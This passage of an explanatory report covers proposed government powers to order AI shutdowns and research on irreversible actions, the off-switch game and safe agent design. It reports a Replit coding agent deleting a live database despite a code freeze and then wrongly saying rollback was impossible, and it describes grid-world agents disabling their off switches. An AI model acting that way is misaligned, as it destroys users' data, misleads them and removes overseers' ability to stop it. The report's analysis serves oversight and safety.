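These orders could be secret. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, compares them with the powers that Britain used to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks. Under the telecoms law, ministers had to name a risky supplier publicly and send it a copy of the order. Under the new proposal, a public notice would only have to name the organization that receives the order, and ministers could forbid that organization from discussing the order. Ministers would normally have to consult the supplier, but they could skip this on national security grounds, which could leave the supplier unaware of the order and so unable to challenge it.

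MPs had already raised concerns about secret orders under the bill. In February, a minister agreed that some mechanism of Parliament would be able to examine even redacted orders (Hansard, 2026). In a later letter, the government said it would give Parliament copies by default, but might use "alternative options" where national security prevented this. One workable alternative would be to show those orders to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which already examines secret material.

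On October 19 the government proposed another amendment, which would help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats but would not give it the power to stop anything, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in British AI policy. The committee praised the government's AI Security Institute but noted that it isn't a regulator. If the institute judged a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, voluntary cooperation would not guarantee any action.

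### The powers of the Commission, California and Congress

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may "request" that a provider restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Despite this wording, a provider that ignores the request can face the same maximum fine as one that breaches the Act's stop-control duty.

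The same article lets the Commission request milder measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal, the harshest measure, doesn't require an evaluation first, only that the request be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would probably evaluate a model anyway, because EU law requires its decisions to be proportionate and a judge would want to see evidence. A provider has two months to challenge a decision in the EU's courts. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

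The Commission normally has to hear the provider first, and it may begin with a "structured dialogue" about possible commitments. This process suits a model with persistently weak safeguards better than an agent that is currently breaking into banks. A withdrawal applies only to the EU market, so the developer could keep running the model elsewhere.

California's proposal is designed more for emergencies. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state could order a shutdown when a company refused to contain a system that had gone awry. Requiring a refusal first is a good idea because the company knows its own systems best and can usually stop them faster than an official can write an order. But the law would need to define refusal, since a company could keep promising a repair without ever refusing. Officials should be able to set a deadline of a few hours and treat missing it as a refusal.

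A California shutdown order could affect the whole world because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. It could also conflict with federal decisions. Transformer reports that none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. If both governments had shutdown powers, the federal government might clear a model while California kept it offline, and the developer would need permission from both to restart it. The two governments would need to agree in advance on whose technical findings to use, which seems difficult given how openly Newsom and Trump disagree about AI. California legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, wants "real shutdown authority" in law.

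The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Refusing a release is less disruptive than withdrawing a model later, because no hospital or bank depends on it yet. But approval before release would not by itself control a model that a developer was still testing, such as one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. It would also help little with a danger discovered a month after release, so the regulator would still need its power to block dangerous models.

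The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could give the regulator its own evidence, so it would not have to rely on a developer's competitor or investor for a warning, as the government did in June. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

### Ordering first and hearing the company later

US law has long let officials act before a hearing when delay could endanger the public. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy food they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards if they were wrong. The argument for acting first is at least as strong when an AI agent is attacking a water company, because a hearing might take days and the attack only minutes, and a shutdown is usually easier to reverse than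 a poisoned water supply.

The people who understand the danger may also disagree about whether it has begun. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that there are no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies could spend the first few hours arguing over definitions, so giving one official the authority to decide has some value.

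Officials acting in a hurry will make mistakes, and their incentives favor unnecessary shutdowns. The public would blame an official much more for leaving a dangerous model running before a disaster than for stopping a harmless one for two weeks. In June the government demanded a shutdown within a day of a warning but took 18 days to lift the restrictions, which suggests that an order can be easier to issue than to withdraw.

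Waiting harms companies and also their customers, who may have had no part in the dispute. A long wait also gives officials more leverage to demand things unrelated to safety. If the company would have stopped the model voluntarily, an order adds this risk without making anyone safer.

A rough calculation helps reconcile the two arguments. If officials see a 5 percent chance of an attack causing $4 billion in damage within a day, and stopping the model would certainly prevent it, waiting a day for a judge has an expected cost of $200 million. If a shutdown costs customers $20 million a day, the officials should act at once. But there is a 95 percent chance that there is no attack to prevent, and a mistaken shutdown that lasted 60 days would cost $1.2 billion.

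The need for speed therefore justifies skipping a hearing only until one can be arranged. Officials should be able to order a shutdown before a hearing, but that does not justify the open-ended order in H.R. 9917.

### Confirmation by a judge

The best single safeguard would be to have a shutdown order take effect immediately but lapse unless a judge confirms it within about seven days. US surveillance law already works this way in emergencies. The attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the wiretapping must stop. Judges on that court have security clearances, so officials can't avoid review by saying their evidence is secret.

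Confirmation by a judge is a much stronger check than the consultation in H.R. 9917. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, so even requiring their consent would add little protection for a company the president disliked, though it might catch an honest mistake. Requiring a judge's approval before any shutdown would protect better against abuse but could delay an urgent shutdown by hours. Having a judge on call at night could perhaps make prior approval workable for the longest or broadest orders.

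Requiring confirmation also shifts the burden of acting from the company to the government. Under H.R. 9917, a company stays offline unless it acts, but an expiring order would require the government to return with evidence to keep it offline. That burden is light if the danger is real, because investigators should know much more after a week than on the first night.

Automatic expiry works reasonably well in federal mining law, which requires inspectors to halt a surface mine that puts the public in imminent danger. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing, and an operator who asks for temporary relief must get an answer within five days. The Supreme Court upheld these immediate stops in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A frontier model usually serves more people than a mine, which is a reason for AI shutdown orders to expire sooner.

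Officials can get around an expiry date by repeatedly renewing a shutdown order, so each renewal should require new findings and a stronger case than the last. Expiry could also allow a rogue system to resume its attack because a court missed a deadline. A judge could prevent this by granting a short extension, which would at least make a named person responsible for the decision.

### Narrow orders and independent tests

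H.R. 9917 requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary does not have to explain why a milder measure would fail. Requiring that explanation would be useful and add little work. In June, for example, officials would have had to write down why suspending certain users or adding a filter was not enough. They might have had a good answer, but a judge could then have tested it.

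An order should also state the result officials want and, where time allows, let the company choose how to achieve it. Officials might know that an agent is attacking hospitals but not whether revoking a credential or stopping a model would end the attack faster. The company would have to prove that its method worked, and officials could still order a full shutdown if it did not.

Independent technical findings would help most in a dispute like the one in June between Anthropic and the government over how much danger a jailbreak revealed. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the natural US body to provide them. However, its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A company in a dispute with the White House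 would therefore have good reason to doubt the center's neutrality, even though the reporting arrangement doesn't prove that anyone has altered a finding.

Private auditors have the opposite problem, because they depend on the companies. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs. California's experts suggest that the state should consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own, and that it should be able to revoke the license of an auditor that loses its independence. This would reduce the pressure but not remove it, because auditors would still need the companies' cooperation.

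A system of independent verifiers will also take time to build. California's order gives officials until May 2027 just to publish the rules for verifiers' applications. In the meantime, a court could appoint its own experts, as US judges already can. The experts should report within the seven days before a confirmation hearing. If officials had to wait for the report before issuing any shutdown order, a slow test could give an attacker another week.

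### Restoring the model

A shutdown should end as soon as the reason for it is gone. To make this enforceable, the order has to state that reason and what would resolve it, such as a filter that blocks a particular jailbreak in an agreed test. If the company passes the test, officials should have perhaps two days to restore access or explain to the judge why not. Hospitals and security teams could get access first, provided they were not part of the danger.

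Sobel's clause is more cautious, since a data center could not reopen until it had reported on the incident and taken measures to prevent another. This is sensible after a real emergency, but the clause sets no deadline for officials to approve the work, so a data center could stay closed after a false alarm while it waits for approval.

Compensating companies for shutdowns would give officials a reason to restore models quickly. H.R. 9917 offers no compensation, while Sobel's clause would let the High Court award it in some cases. But a government facing an enormous payout might hesitate to order a shutdown when it should. Paying only for days after the company had passed the agreed test would avoid most of this problem, because the government would owe nothing unless officials were slow to restore the model.

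## How should an AI agent weigh actions that cannot be undone?

An AI agent should usually need stronger reasons for an action it can't undo than for one it can, because an irreversible action removes the chance to use what people learn later. It should leave the decision to a person when that person's judgment is good enough to be worth the wait. Researchers have expressed both ideas mathematically, mostly for very simple simulated worlds, and have found several ways the ideas can fail.

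### Degrees of reversibility

Few actions are simply reversible or irreversible. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent orders $10,000 of timber. It can cancel free of charge until the supplier cuts the wood at noon. After that, the supplier will buy the timber back for $6,000, but nobody will take it back once the workshop has stained it. How reversible the order is depends on what people want restored, how fully, at what cost and by when. A refund would return the company's money, but it wouldn't undo the disclosure if the order had revealed a secret design to the supplier.

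Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, give a formal definition for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. For an action a in a state s, the degree of reversibility within K steps is:

φK(s, a) = the highest probability of returning to s within K steps after taking a

"Highest" means the agent does whatever gives it the best chance of returning to the earlier state. If its best chance of recalling an email before the deadline is 30 percent, the degree of reversibility is 0.3. Under this definition, an action is reversible only if the probability of returning is 1 when the agent has unlimited time.

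This definition covers the deadline and the chance of success but leaves out the cost. It also requires the exact earlier state, so replacing a broken vase with an identical one wouldn't count. In a real office no state ever recurs exactly, since at least the time will have changed, so a designer has to decide which differences to ignore. A more useful measure would be the lowest cost of restoring something of equal worth by a given time. For the timber order, that would be nothing before noon, $4,000 after it, and $10,000 once the wood is stained.

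### The value of waiting

Economists worked out why irreversibility matters long before anyone built AI agents. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land. People who preserve a valley can still build on it later, but they can't get it back once they have built. If they may learn more about its value by waiting, they should be more cautious about building than average costs and benefits alone would justify. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

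The OECD describes "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting has no such value if no new information will arrive.

For example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a hotel will order 200 oak tables. Today the purchasing agent can buy oak cut to the hotel's unusual size for $40,000. The oak will be worth $70,000 to the company if the hotel orders and $20,000 as scrap if it doesn't. Buying today is therefore worth $5,000 on average, since the company is equally likely to gain $30,000 or lose $20,000. The hotel will decide within a week, but by then the oak will cost $44,000. If the agent waits and buys only if the hotel orders, the company has a 50 percent chance of gaining $26,000, so waiting is worth $13,000 on average.

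Waiting is better by $8,000, even though the price goes up. Economists use "option value" for two different amounts, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. The quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to wait. If the agent waited but learned nothing, buying at the higher price would be worth only $1,000, so the quasi-option value is $12,000. Investment theorists use the net advantage of keeping the choice open, which is the $8,000. An agent deciding whether to wait needs the $8,000 figure because it includes the cost of the delay.

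If the supplier accepted returns for a full refund, buying today would be worth $15,000, which is more than waiting would be worth. The agent has less reason to wait when it can undo its purchase.

### Relative reachability

The calculation about the oak works because the agent knows what the company wants. Designers often specify only the task and forget to include things that people take for granted. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to go around a vase in its path. Researchers have therefore tried adding a general penalty for side effects, so that designers don't have to list each one.

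*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the agent a total reward of r − βd, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized.

The simplest choice for d is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But then any irreversible action receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how much of the future the agent has put out of reach:

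d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states s, where b is the baseline state and c is the current one. R(x; s) is 1 if x is already s, 0 if the agent can never reach s from x, and otherwise falls slightly with each step needed to get there. If it falls by 1 percent a step, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90.

The researchers tested the penalty in grid worlds, which are small simulated boards. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Neither push is exactly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. If the board had 100 states, and the push to the right put 5 of them out of reach and the push into the corner put 40, the relative reachability penalties would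 be 0.05 and 0.40, while the simpler penalty would be 1 for both. In the tests, agents with the simpler penalty pushed the box into the corner, while those with relative reachability took the longer route.

### The choice of baseline

The agent's behavior also depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It takes a dish off the belt in a sushi restaurant, so that a customer can't eat it |
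| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest step | It leaves a door open, and the wind breaks a vase inside |

Krakovna and colleagues favored stepwise inaction, which avoided the problems with the sushi and the conveyor belt. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a later paper by several of the same researchers (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of the open door. An agent has to open a door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will break a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing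 by closing the door.

An agent is wrong to undo its own effects in the conveyor belt example but right to do so in the door example. A baseline can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because the difference depends on what people wanted.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random:

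penalty = Σ |Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

R is the reward for the task. Qi(s, a) is the most the agent could eventually earn on extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is the total it could earn on all the extra goals after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent could earn 10 and 6 on two extra goals if it does nothing, but 7 and 8 if it moves a machine. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 16, so with λ at 0.67 the agent's reward falls by about 0.21. Random goals can work because breaking an expensive machine makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the agent's designers meant to specify.

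The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent can achieve more if it prevents its own shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

The researchers compared several methods in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. AUP passed all five tests, but a version of AUP that counted only losses disabled the switch. The researchers' version of relative reachability disabled the switch and put the vase back, although the researchers who introduced that method found that another version did not put the vase back.

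AUP's success with the switch depended on a perfect simulator that let the agent look several steps ahead. A version without the simulator disabled the switch. That version compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. With the paper's settings and staying on as the only extra goal, this comparison gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give about 250. The result is encouraging but fragile, because an agent in a real company has no perfect simulator.

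### Larger tests and later methods

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that its reward ignored. AUP needed only one extra goal to reduce these side effects. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the AUP agent earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of the ordinary agent's side effects.

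The other results were more mixed. In one task AUP removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and in another it earned less reward than the ordinary agent. A crude penalty for any change from the starting layout protected the green cells better in both of these tasks, where little changed by itself. But when new cells kept appearing, an agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The AUP agent stopped moving entirely when the researchers set λ, the strength of its penalty, too high.

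A 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to carry out possible later tasks. This helps when the current task requires something irreversible, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state loses that reward once it breaks an egg, so the reward no longer discourages further irreversible damage, such as burning down the kitchen. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins that disappear when collected, such an agent caused two side effects per round, as many as an agent with no extra reward. The agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible caused none, and a version that could scale to larger problems caused about 0.5.

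Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reviewed this work and concluded that early results seemed promising but important problems remained, including how to choose the strength of the penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. Their method raises the penalty after a harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target.

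The method limits the long-run rate of failures, which suits frequent, modest harms. It is less reassuring for an agent that could delete a company's only backup, because even a single failure could not be undone.

### Learning which actions are irreversible

All these penalties require predicting what an agent will be able to do later. Grinsztajn and colleagues found an easier clue in the order of events. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains it with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass dropped from a table is always on the table first and in pieces on the floor afterwards. A ball bounces back, so someone looking at two snapshots of its motion couldn't tell which came first.

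The researchers trained a neural network to tell which of two moments in an agent's experience came first. If the network is very confident about the order, the change between them is probably irreversible. The method gives each action a score. In theory, the chance that the agent, behaving as it does now, will return to where it was before the action is at most twice that score, so a score of 0.05 means at most a 10 percent chance.

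They used the scores in two ways. One was to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for irreversible actions, so that it could still take them when the reward was large enough. They tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. Only about 1 percent of actions in the game are irreversible, but roughly half the levels can't be finished without taking one. The agent with the penalty solved virtually all of a set of 1,000 levels.

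The other use was a filter that rejected any action below a chosen score. With a strict filter, an agent that chose its moves at random kept a pole balanced on a cart for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while two standard learning methods managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another test, an agent with a filter learned to cross a field without ever stepping on the grass, although it learned more slowly. A filter that is too strict can prevent an agent from learning its task at all, and in Sokoban it would make about half the levels impossible.

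The scores can also be wrong when an agent is only following a habit. If it always checks the stock before prices, the order looks irreversible even though nothing prevents the agent from going back. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) make this criticism in *Learning to Undo* and instead count how often the agent returns within a set number of steps. They combined this estimate with a mechanism that put the agent back after a bad move, and reduced falls in a simple cliff-walking task by more than 99.8 percent. Most of the gain came from putting the agent back, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible after a bank transfer.

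An agent can also use such an estimate to decide when to ask a person for help. *When to Ask for Help (2022)* does this by training a classifier to recognize states from which the agent can't recover. Whether asking is a good idea depends on how reliable the person is.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes that question with a game between a person and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, ignoring the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch it off.

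If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting for their decision, because only good actions go ahead. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad. A robot certain of the action's value would gain nothing by waiting, and would defer only to a person who never made a mistake.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 6, because the overseer allows the action only when it is good.

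Suppose the overseer blocks a good action with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability. The good action goes ahead with probability 0.6 × (1 − e) and the bad one with probability 0.4 × e. Deferring is therefore worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4.

This assumes that a blocked action is lost for good. If people can discover that a good action was wrongly blocked and carry it out later, they lose 2 of the 10 and recover 8. A good action is wrongly blocked with probability 0.6e, so this adds 8 × 0.6e = 4.8e to the value of deferring, which becomes 6 − 5.2e. The limit on the overseer's error rate rises to about 0.77.

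| Overseer's error rate | Act at once | Defer, if a block is final | Defer, if a wrong block can be put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 4.96 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 3.92 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 2 | −2 | 1.84 |

A reversible stop can therefore work with a less reliable overseer. Deferring to someone who is wrong 60 percent of the time can still help, because most of the benefit comes from the delay rather than the overseer's judgment. During the delay, people find out whether the action was good, as in the oak example. If people noticed only half of the wrongly blocked actions, the limit would fall to about 0.53.

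By contrast, the case for deferring is weaker when the action itself is easier to undo. If people could undo the bad outcome, reducing the loss from 10 to 3, acting at once would be worth 4.8. If the overseer's block were final, deferring would be worth 6 − 7.2e, which is better only if the overseer erred less than about 17 percent of the time. An agent should therefore ask most readily when its action is hard to undo and a mistaken stop is easy to undo.

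Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula, assuming that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

advantage of waiting = σ² × (the person's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the chance of being overruled)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ measures the uncertainty in that estimate. Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and whether the toddler presses a big red button would depend little on how well the car drives, so the formula favors ignoring the button.

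Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain, but a robot that is too uncertain becomes useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* describes the need to finely balance the robot's uncertainty against the person's irrationality. The original game assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

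*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* instead treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. This is closer to how people use stop buttons. Someone may halt the purchasing agent because they saw a fraud alert, without having any opinion about oak. The agent shouldn't treat its confidence about the price as a reason to resist.

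### Objections to preferring reversible actions

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the hotel's oak were the last batch, with only a 30 percent chance of still being available next week, waiting would be worth $3,900, less than the $5,000 from buying today. A medical agent that waits for approval while an infection spreads could do much more serious harm. An agent therefore has to compare what each choice, including waiting, rules out.

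The same problem affects penalties that use inaction as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to work out such a baseline for every task. For a purchasing agent, it might be to keep paying existing suppliers and make no new commitments.

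Other people can exploit an agent's caution about irreversible actions. A supplier could claim that canceling a contract is irreversible so that the agent keeps paying, and a swindler could promise a full refund to make a bad purchase look safe. The agent should judge reversibility from sources the other party doesn't control, such as the bank's rules on recalling payments. Reluctance to interfere can also be a weakness. An agent that lets a customer eat sushi because that would have happened without the agent might let a thief steal for the same reason.

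The off-switch game also assumes that the overseer is trying to do what is best. An overseer acting in bad faith could block every good action and allow every bad one, which would make e equal to 1 and deferring worth −4. Officials and company insiders could have reasons to misuse a switch. But letting the agent decide which overseers are honest would be risky, because an agent with a mistaken goal could conclude that anyone who tried to stop it was acting in bad faith.

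It would be safer to make stopping easy and to require more than one person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. Suppose either of two overseers can block an action, and one is honest and always right while the other is dishonest. The honest overseer always blocks the bad action, so the most harm the dishonest one can do is block the good action, and the value is 0 instead of −4. If people later discover the dishonesty and can still carry out the good action at a loss of 2, the value rises to 4.8. This arrangement offers much less protection when delay itself causes harm, because a dishonest overseer can then cause that harm just by blocking the action.

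## How can agents be built to stop safely and undo their work?

An agent is easiest to stop safely if it leaves the irreversible parts of a job until last and keeps a record that lets someone else take over. Most of the techniques for this come from databases and banking and are decades old. They work well inside a single system, but they can't undo some effects outside it, such as a customer having read an email.

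### Sorting the steps of a job

Suppose the furniture maker asks an agent to move its database of 8,000 customers to a new provider, email those customers a link to their new accounts, and pay 40 invoices, including the old provider's final bill. Some steps, such as reading the old records or drafting the email, change nothing. Copying the records is reversible, because the agent can delete the copy. A mistaken payment to a regular supplier needs compensation, because the company can't take the money back without the supplier's help. Sending the email is irreversible, and so is deleting the old database and its backups.

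In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use similar classes and add one for actions that are hard to reverse without a person or an outside process, such as changes to who has access. They rated 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115 as irreversible. The ratings were AI-assisted drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, and changed 73, mostly to a more serious class.

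Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. If that estimate is roughly right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action without interrupting its agents often.

A tool's name isn't enough to classify an action, though. Payments made with the same tool can call for compensation or be irreversible, depending on who receives the money. Even reading can be risky, because an agent that has read a customer list could leak it by opening a web address that contains customers' names. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any action their system doesn't recognize as irreversible, which is a sensible default even though it causes some unnecessary delays.

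### Leaving the irreversible steps until last

An agent that followed the furniture maker's request carelessly might pay the old provider's final bill and close the account before anyone had checked the new database. If closing the account deleted the old records, a faulty copy would then be the only one. A safer order would be:

| Step | Class | What people can do if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
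| Read the records, check the invoices and draft the email | Changes nothing | Correct the draft |
| Copy the records to the new database | Reversible | Delete the copy and start again |
| Switch the website to the new database | Reversible, but harder once new orders arrive | Switch back and move the new orders |
| Pay the invoices | Needs compensation | Ask for a refund or credit |
| Email the customers | Irreversible | Send a correction |
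| Delete the old database and its backups | Irreversible | Nothing |

After switching to the new database, the company could use it for a few days before sending the email, while keeping the old one. Most faults would show up while they were still easy to fix.

This order isn't always possible. An invoice may be due before the switch, or customers may need a warning that the website will be down. The agent could send a short notice that stays true even if the move fails, such as "our website will be unavailable on Sunday morning", and wait to send the account links until the new database works.

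### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes first.

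The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY quotes his later post that "the rollback did work", although Fortune (2025) describes him recovering the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Its statement about the rollback was no more reliable than its compliance with the freeze. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost data that was recoverable. People should therefore use documentation and tests to learn what is reversible before an accident happens.

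Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is probably the most important change, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

A few days later the engineer Vanlightly came across a similar case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. By the user's account, the agent tried to create a folder and didn't detect that the command failed. It then moved the files to the missing folder, and each one overwrote the one before. The agent could have prevented the loss by checking that the folder existed.

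### Dry runs, snapshots and transactions

In a dry run, the agent works out what it would do and reports the result without doing it. The furniture maker might see that the agent was about to copy 8,000 records, make 40 payments totaling $61,000 and send 8,400 emails. The extra 400 emails would suggest duplicates in the list. A dry run takes time and often needs a test system that resembles the real one. It is unreliable when the two differ, for example if the new database rejects names with accents and the test data contain none. Its results can also go out of date if someone changes the records before the real run.

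A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment, and a rollback restores that copy. Snapshots take up storage, and people have to practice restoring them to know that they work. The agent's credentials should not allow it to delete snapshots, or one mistake could destroy both the data and its backup.

Even a perfect rollback can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone else had changed after the agent did. Restoring the whole file erased the later change in all eight tests. A method that removed only the agent's change worked in the four tests where the two changes were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both changes were on the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out.

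They found the same problem in other software. With Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, the standard undo command removed a colleague's later commit (a saved set of changes) from the project's latest version and left the agent's commit in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a test that checked only for that would have counted the rollback as a success. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often rollbacks go wrong in practice. But the furniture maker could lose orders in the same way if 60 arrived after the switch and someone restored the previous day's snapshot.

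The agent's memory must also match what people restore. If someone empties the new database but the agent's notes still list 5,000 records as copied, it may skip those records when it resumes. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and its surroundings together, while keeping some information from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates facts that a rollback makes false from lessons that are still useful. The agent should forget that it copied the records but remember that accented names caused an error. It must also remember every email it sent, because the rollback didn't unsend them.

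Databases can avoid some of these problems with transactions, which are groups of changes that happen either completely or not at all. If the power fails after 99 of the 100 records in a transaction, the database discards all 99. However, other users may have to wait, because the database can lock the records until the transaction ends. An agent should therefore copy 8,000 records in small batches instead of one transaction.

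A transaction also covers only the systems that take part in it, which rarely include a bank or an email service. Rollback can fail even in a database. One tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested made each update permanent before reporting back, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as a transaction, which counts as complete only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for whatever the agent has done.

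### Compensation, delays and spending limits

In 1987, database researchers proposed a way of organizing compensation called a saga. A saga divides a long job into steps and gives each one a matching step that makes up for it. If the job fails, the system carries out the matching steps in reverse order. For example, if the agent had paid a carrier to deliver some new tables and then reserved a date with the customer, it would cancel the date before asking the carrier for a refund.

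*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this method to language-model agents. The system saves the inputs, outputs and reasoning behind each step, so it can compensate for a step even if the agent that took it is no longer available. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the details that each compensating step needs. A model that misread the records could refund the wrong amount. Having ordinary software copy the amount and reference number from the log would be safer.

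Somebody has to design a compensating step for every action, which is a lot of work for an agent with hundreds of tools. Compensation can also fail because the other party refuses, or because it doesn't repair the harm. An apology might satisfy a customer who received an email twice, but not one whose address the company sent to a stranger.

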